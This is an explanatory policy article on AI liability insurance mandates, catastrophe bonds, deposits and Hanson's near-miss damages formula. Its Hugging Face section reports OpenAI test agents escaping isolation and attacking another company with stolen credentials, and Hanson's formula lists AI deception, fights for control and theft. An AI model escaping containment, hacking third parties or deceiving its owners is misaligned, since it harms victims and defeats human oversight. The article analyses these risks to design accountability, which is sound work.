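The premium might not influence developers much. If better safety practices cut a developer's rate from 10 to 6 per cent, the developer would save $80 million a year, which is less than the roughly $90 million Anthropic took in each day in the first half of 2026. The saving would pay for many security engineers, but it probably wouldn't persuade a developer to delay an important release by a month. The threat of being refused cover would be far stronger, because a developer without cover would be breaking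 the law, so in practice the mutual would have something like a licensing power over its members.

Competitors with that power might use it to exclude a newcomer, or might tolerate one another's bad practices in return for the same tolerance. Trout says a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a company. To enforce this, Congress would probably have to require written reasons for a refusal and let an insurance regulator review them.

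Trout thinks an insurance mandate would work much better with strict liability. When courts judge carelessness by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can lose money by financing research that raises the standard, because more of its customers will then fall short of it. Under strict liability, such research can only reduce the insurer's claims.

### Can a trillion-dollar company be judgment-proof?

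Many supporters of mandates fear that developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause. In 2025 Trout examined whether they could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid. Smaller developers probably couldn't, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to raise more money from investors.

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A company that rich already stands to lose its own money on the first $2 billion of damage. Insurance would remove that risk, so the mandate could make the company less careful unless it came with a large deductible or close supervision.

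Trout's case holds despite this because it rests mainly on other problems. Developers are racing for a market that may have few winners. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals copy the results. An accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, yet each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. The company most willing to race may also be the one most likely to underestimate the danger. An insurer could correct these mistakes, but only if it understood the technology well enough to disagree with its customers about the risk.

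### Losses no insurer can pay

Some disasters would cost more than any private insurance could cover. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times the $20 billion that insurers might be able to cover. He supports adding several measures to an insurance mandate to address losses that insurers could not cover.

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared residual liability in 2025. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of damage, and the developer responsible can pay $20 billion, including its insurance. Five other developers would each pay $6 billion of the remaining $30 billion. This resembles the second layer of American nuclear insurance and would give every developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But reactor owners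 mostly don't compete for the same customers, and they let one another's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers guard their methods, so they would probably need a mutual insurer or another outside body to inspect them. Equal shares could also ruin a small company that had done nothing wrong.

Weil proposes that when a developer's practices do some harm and almost cause a much larger catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $20 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such escapes would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court would add $1 billion, a thousandth of $1 trillion. The developer can pay that but could never pay for the catastrophe itself, so the added damages give it a reason to prevent escapes.

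A court would struggle to set the sum, which would be $10 billion if one escape in 100 led to catastrophe and $100 million if one in 10,000 did. American constitutional law is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual damages would seldom be lawful. In this example the limit would be about $180 million, less than a fifth of what Weil's method requires.

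The government could also sell insurance against disasters too large for the market. Trout proposes that it charge developers according to their risk and spend the money on safety. For a disaster that nobody would survive, the premium would be a tax to discourage the danger, since nobody would be left to compensate. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. A free government guarantee would avoid this problem but give developers less reason to take care. Shared liability would be the easiest of these additions for officials and judges to administer, because they would not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

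### What cyber insurance predicts

Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) recalls that many people once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to find out which defences worked and reward customers for using them. The market grew, but insurers mostly kept basing premiums on customers' revenue and industry.

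Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have even more trouble. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, so its insurer can't record the loss as an AI claim. Models change so fast that old claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. Experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and testing, but not on which safeguards work best. Under pressure to limit claims, insurers might tell developers to adopt safeguards that look good in court but do little to prevent harm. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for harms that are frequent and easy to see, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

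Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on some defences to require, including multi-factor authentication. An insurer can also deliberately attack an AI model to see how it fails, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. Even a crude premium that rises with the number of users gives a developer a reason to expand more slowly, although it doesn't reward the developer for doing so safely.

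The comparison with cyber insurance applies more to Weil's mandate than to Trout's. A developer that must buy from a single mutual can't switch to a less demanding insurer, and a $2 billion policy justifies a much closer inspection than a small company's cyber policy. But a monopoly insurer would still have to find out which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators have the same problem, and want them to start with audits, tests and compulsory reporting of harm. These would also help an insurer, so regulation and compulsory insurance need not compete.

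### Can anyone set a price?

An AI catastrophe doesn't fit the usual idea of an insurable risk well. In a Geneva Association assessment cited by CSIS, generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and had difficulty meeting five more, mainly because insurers can't see which models customers use or whether their safeguards exist.

Weil answers that an insurer can offer coverage without knowing the true probability, as long as it can find a price at which it is willing to risk its own money. Insurers did this when they covered satellite launches before any satellite had been lost. The policy limit helps by capping the insurer's loss. But a price based on so little evidence may be badly wrong, and a mutual with no competitors could overcharge without being undercut.

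Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. The US cyber insurance market is now worth $16.6 billion a year. It took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. A similar delay may be tolerable for insurance against chatbot errors, but it would leave frontier developers uninsured while they released many generations of models.

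### Would a mandate displace direct regulation?

Lawmakers who believe insurers have AI under control may see less need to build expertise in government. Trout takes this worry seriously but argues that private and public rules often support each other. American car insurers, for example, lobbied the government to require airbags. But the history of cyber insurance supports the worry. Schwarcz and Wolff note that Congress didn't pass a general reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Congress could avoid a similar delay with AI by requiring incident reports in the same law that requires insurance.

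Insurers might also lobby to weaken liability, since that would reduce the claims they pay. Trout cites a study of the limits the United States placed on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had influenced them.

Fines and damages cannot deter a disaster that leaves no working courts to impose them. Weil accepts this, but expects insurance to reduce such dangers indirectly, because the precautions against smaller losses are largely the same: protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. This is plausible for an agent that escapes and attacks other companies, but less so for a model that behaves well under observation and causes no smaller accidents first, since insurers would have no claims to learn from.

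### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents took part without human instruction, according to Rosanes (2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*).

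Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $20 million (an invented figure). Hugging Face might claim on its own cyber policy, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported that insurers were unsure whether an AI agent fits the usual definition of an attacker. Hugging Face or its insurer could also sue OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI reportedly bought cover for emerging AI risks, which might pay if it includes accidents during internal tests.

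Weil's mandate would make payment more certain, because the policy would cover all of the developer's operations. Insurance under Trout's mandate wouldn't pay anything, because a $20 million loss is far from a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill probably wouldn't apply either, unless a court decided that the attack had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

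California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and also seeks its profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI would probably have to pay any penalties itself. According to FindLaw, California law forbids insurance from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues over unfair business practices. The law firm Severson & Werson says that an insurer needn't pay for the defence in such a suit either, whatever the policy says. The ban keeps OpenAI's own money at stake, but it also leaves insurers with no financial reason to prevent conduct that leads only to penalties.

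The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing and that the test environment had known weaknesses. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' computers, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are true, there were many problems for an underwriter to find. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

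A questionnaire would probably have missed all this, because OpenAI had publicly said that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. An underwriter would have had to try to break out of the test environment, or stage a harmless escape and time how long OpenAI took to notice. Weil's mandate would have given the insurer an opportunity to run these tests if the experimental models came from a new frontier training run.

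The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It doesn't say how many of these incidents came before the attack. Dated reports of them would give insurers some of the loss history they lack. A yearly review would have been too slow to catch warnings that appeared only weeks before the attack. Either mandate would need to require developers to tell their insurer about each loss of control within days, even if it harmed nobody.

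## Could AI developers post a bond?

Lawmakers have proposed licences, verifiers and compulsory insurance for frontier AI, but have paid little attention to bonds. Any bill to make AI developers or deployers post a surety bond or a cash deposit has attracted little notice. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes private lawsuits, civil penalties and parental-consent rules for chatbots. Researchers rarely discuss surety bonds either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses four ways to cover the largest AI losses: an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

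An ordinary surety bond may be a poor fit for frontier developers, because a surety mainly wants to know whether its customer could repay it. It could read a rich developer's accounts and back the company for a few hundred million dollars without learning anything about the safety of the developer's models. The more developed proposals therefore put investors' money or the developer's own money at risk instead.

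### A bond that investors pay for

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti co-founded a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could profit from such a market.

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover. A separate legal entity sells the bond to investors such as hedge funds and keeps their $500 million in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI disaster happens before the bond matures, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond matures. The money is available even if the disaster bankrupts the developer.

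Despite the name, this is closer to insurance than to a surety bond, because the investors can't reclaim their loss from the developer.

If investors have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the $500 million they put into the bond, their expected loss is $5 million a year. If they want three times that amount in return, the developer must pay them $15 million a year on top of the safe interest rate.

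Reti and Weil expect a higher price. They guess that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent a year and would want to be paid 10 to 14 per cent, which is $50 million to $70 million on a $500 million bond. The insurers Trout consulted about catastrophe cover would charge 6 to 10 per cent. Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because investors must deposit a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same reserves to back many policies. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

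If annual payments were 10 to 14 per cent of the pool, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a pool of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by rules that made the bonds compulsory. They suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence.

### What the price would reveal

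A traded bond would put a public price on AI risk, but the price would be hard to interpret because outsiders would not know what multiple of their expected loss investors were demanding. If investors accept 3 per cent above the safe rate and want three times their expected loss, they think the chance of a payout is 1 per cent a year. If they want six times their expected loss, the same 3 per cent implies a chance of 0.5 per cent.

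Investors would probably want a high multiple. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, which is much of the appeal of hurricane bonds. An AI disaster would probably push down AI shares just as the bondholders lost their money, and many investors already depend on those shares. Since ChatGPT appeared, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to Trout and colleagues. Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that would cost money, and investors would want the coupon to cover it.

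Comparing prices would be more useful than looking at any single price. If two developers sold bonds with identical terms, and one had to pay 3 per cent and the other 6, investors' general dislike of AI risk couldn't easily explain the gap. A sudden jump in one developer's rate after an accident would also be informative.

Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed, or investors might not have understood what they were being offered. Trout and colleagues expect developers to know far more about the risk than buyers, so someone would still have to pay for a costly assessment before a sale. The same problem left cyber insurers with little influence over their customers. Trout and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits.

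Reti and Weil would supply the missing information with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices. A developer with a worse score would pay a higher coupon. Reti and Weil liken the index to credit ratings, a discouraging comparison because those ratings failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The index could avoid the same failure only if someone other than the developers chose and paid the people who calculate the score.

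### When to release the money

A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind at a named weather station passes a set speed. An AI bond has no such simple measurement. Reti and Weil consider three triggers:

- A court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate but slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and few investors would leave their money in an account that long.
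- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This would pay quickly, but the event might not match the damage.
- AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless rival.

Under one proposal, a technical failure would freeze the bond money, and a court would later decide whether to release it.

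A measurable trigger could be a poor guide to how much harm was done. The attack on Hugging Face might well have met a trigger based on unauthorised access, although the damage was far from catastrophic. A trigger could also miss a catastrophe. One reader of Reti and Weil's article asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or gave someone access to a biological weapon that the person then used. Thousands could die, but a trigger that required an AI system to have controlled something itself might not be met.

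With $500 million at stake, investors would have a strong incentive to dispute a doubtful case. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs, so the contract would have to let an independent party read them.

### A deposit against the worst plausible damage

An older proposal puts the company's own money at risk. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) deals with pollution whose effects nobody yet understands. A company would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the company would get it back only if it could prove that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If the damage did happen, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

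The deposit doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of harm, which AI insurers struggle to do. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, distinguish risk, where the chance of harm is known, from true uncertainty, where it isn't. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been so many. For a new chemical, scientists may be able to describe the worst case without knowing how likely it is. The company can get part of its money back early by paying for research that rules out the worst case, or by switching to a safer process. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, argues that when an activity has no precedent, experiments done beforehand are the only source of information about its effects.

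Suppose an AI developer had to deposit $10 billion before releasing a model. The developer might get $4 billion back if independent tests showed that the model couldn't help anyone make a dangerous virus, and another $3 billion after a year of use without a serious incident. But good results for one model are weak evidence about a more capable successor, so the developer would have to make a new deposit for each new model, every few months. If the developer had published the model's weights, it might never get the remaining $3 billion back, because it couldn't withdraw the copies.

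The deposit would also be expensive. If it earned 4 per cent and the developer could have earned 12 per cent by investing in its own business, the cost would be $800 million a year. Costanza and Cornwell expected the gap between these returns to be minimal on average, but companies racing to build data centres probably have better uses for cash than most. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists shortage of cash, moral hazard and legal restrictions among the main limits of the idea.

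Costanza and Cornwell accepted that deposits would favour large companies, but argued that a business that can't pay for the damage it might do shouldn't pass that cost to the public. Small firms, they said, could pool their money or choose less dangerous work. Applied to AI, this argument leads to a ban on some models. The deposit for a model that might plausibly help to start a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would be $16 trillion on the estimate Weil cites, which no group of companies could pay.

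The size of the deposit therefore depends on which disasters count as plausible. Costanza and Cornwell wanted a court-like body to settle disputes over refunds, using the latest independent science and placing the burden of proof on the company. AI experts disagree about whether the worst case is a costly cyberattack or human extinction, so this body would have a great deal of discretion. Officials may also give in to pressure and set deposits too low. Colorado's Summitville Mine needed more than $150 million of clean-up, but its bond was only about $5 million.

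### Hanson's formula for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson would wait until harm occurs and then make the developer pay damages much greater than the harm. *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) addresses "foom", slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a rule that would help a great deal if the danger is real and impose little burden if it isn't. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, in which an AI system tries to deceive its owners or escape but fails. Heavy damages for near misses would give developers a reason to prevent both the near misses and the disasters.

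Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
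- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2 and the attack on Hugging Face did $20 million of harm (all invented figures). A court might count three conditions, because the agents were general-purpose, acted on their own and used stolen credentials. OpenAI would then owe ($10 million + $20 million) × 2³, or $240 million. If the court also found that OpenAI had monitored the agents negligently, as California alleges, the sum would double to $480 million. If it also treated the agents' escape from the test environment as a fight for control, the sum would double again to $960 million.

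Weil's version of punitive damages requires a court to estimate how likely a near miss was to become a catastrophe. Counting conditions is easier, but each doubtful answer doubles the amount owed. There is no evidence that doubling is the right increase. The Supreme Court's limit of about nine times the actual damages could be an obstacle here too, since even the $240 million is 12 times the harm.

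Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in this kind of disaster, said he could see the rule helping if it were enforced worldwide. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *foom liability*, at first describes the proposal as almost a total ban, then calls it preferable to any likely pause in AI research. It would require the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Trout expects insurers to refuse catastrophe cover much above $500 million, so for now the proposal looks closer to a near-total ban, unless developers could insure one another.

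### If nobody can see the precautions

Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, and the disaster would use up a $500 million bond or deposit. Bond investors again want three times their expected loss. The table leaves out the cost of tying up the deposit, which is the same with or without the precaution.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
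|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond, investors can observe the precaution | $30m | $15m | $15m |
| Catastrophe bond, investors cannot observe it | $30m | $30m | None |
| Deposit of the developer's own money | $10m | $5m | $5m |

A bond would give the developer three times as much reason to take the precaution as a deposit would if investors were well informed, but no reason if they were poorly informed. In the latter case, the bond could make a rich developer less careful by covering a loss it would otherwise have paid for itself. A deposit would give the developer a reason to take the precaution whether or not anyone was monitoring it. Hanson's insurers would face the same problem as the bond investors, but claims for near misses would come more often than claims for catastrophes, so the insurers would have more chance to learn which precautions work.

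Even $15 million is only about four hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, too little to delay a major release.

### Disasters larger than the bond

Investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $1 trillion, so they have no reason to accept a lower coupon from a developer that makes the largest disasters less severe. A second bond that paid out only if damage exceeded, say, $100 billion would put a price on those disasters, even if it held too little money to compensate the victims.

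No bond can put a price on human extinction, because the investors wouldn't be alive to bear the loss. Reti and Weil hope that the precautions developers take to lower their coupons will also make extinction less likely, and Hanson similarly relies on near misses. Neither approach would offer much protection against a system that gave no warning.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes government insurance that wouldn't depend on anyone setting money aside. The government would set risk-based fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and would reward those experts using a scoring method designed to make honest answers earn the most. The survey could put a price on a disaster of any size, but honest experts may still be badly wrong. Developers would influence how the government spent the fees, because public money would top up the safety research projects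 they chose to support.

Bonds look more practical for smaller and shorter risks. For example, a developer could deposit $200 million before testing agents that might be able to break out, and get it back once an outside evaluator had checked the logs and found no escape. If the test took three months and the money could have earned 8 percentage points more a year elsewhere, the deposit would cost the developer $4 million. If an agent did escape, a victim such as Hugging Face could be paid from the deposit within weeks. A rich developer could pay the same damages after a lawsuit, so the main benefits of a bond would be that victims are paid sooner and that the developer has to prove its agents didn't escape.
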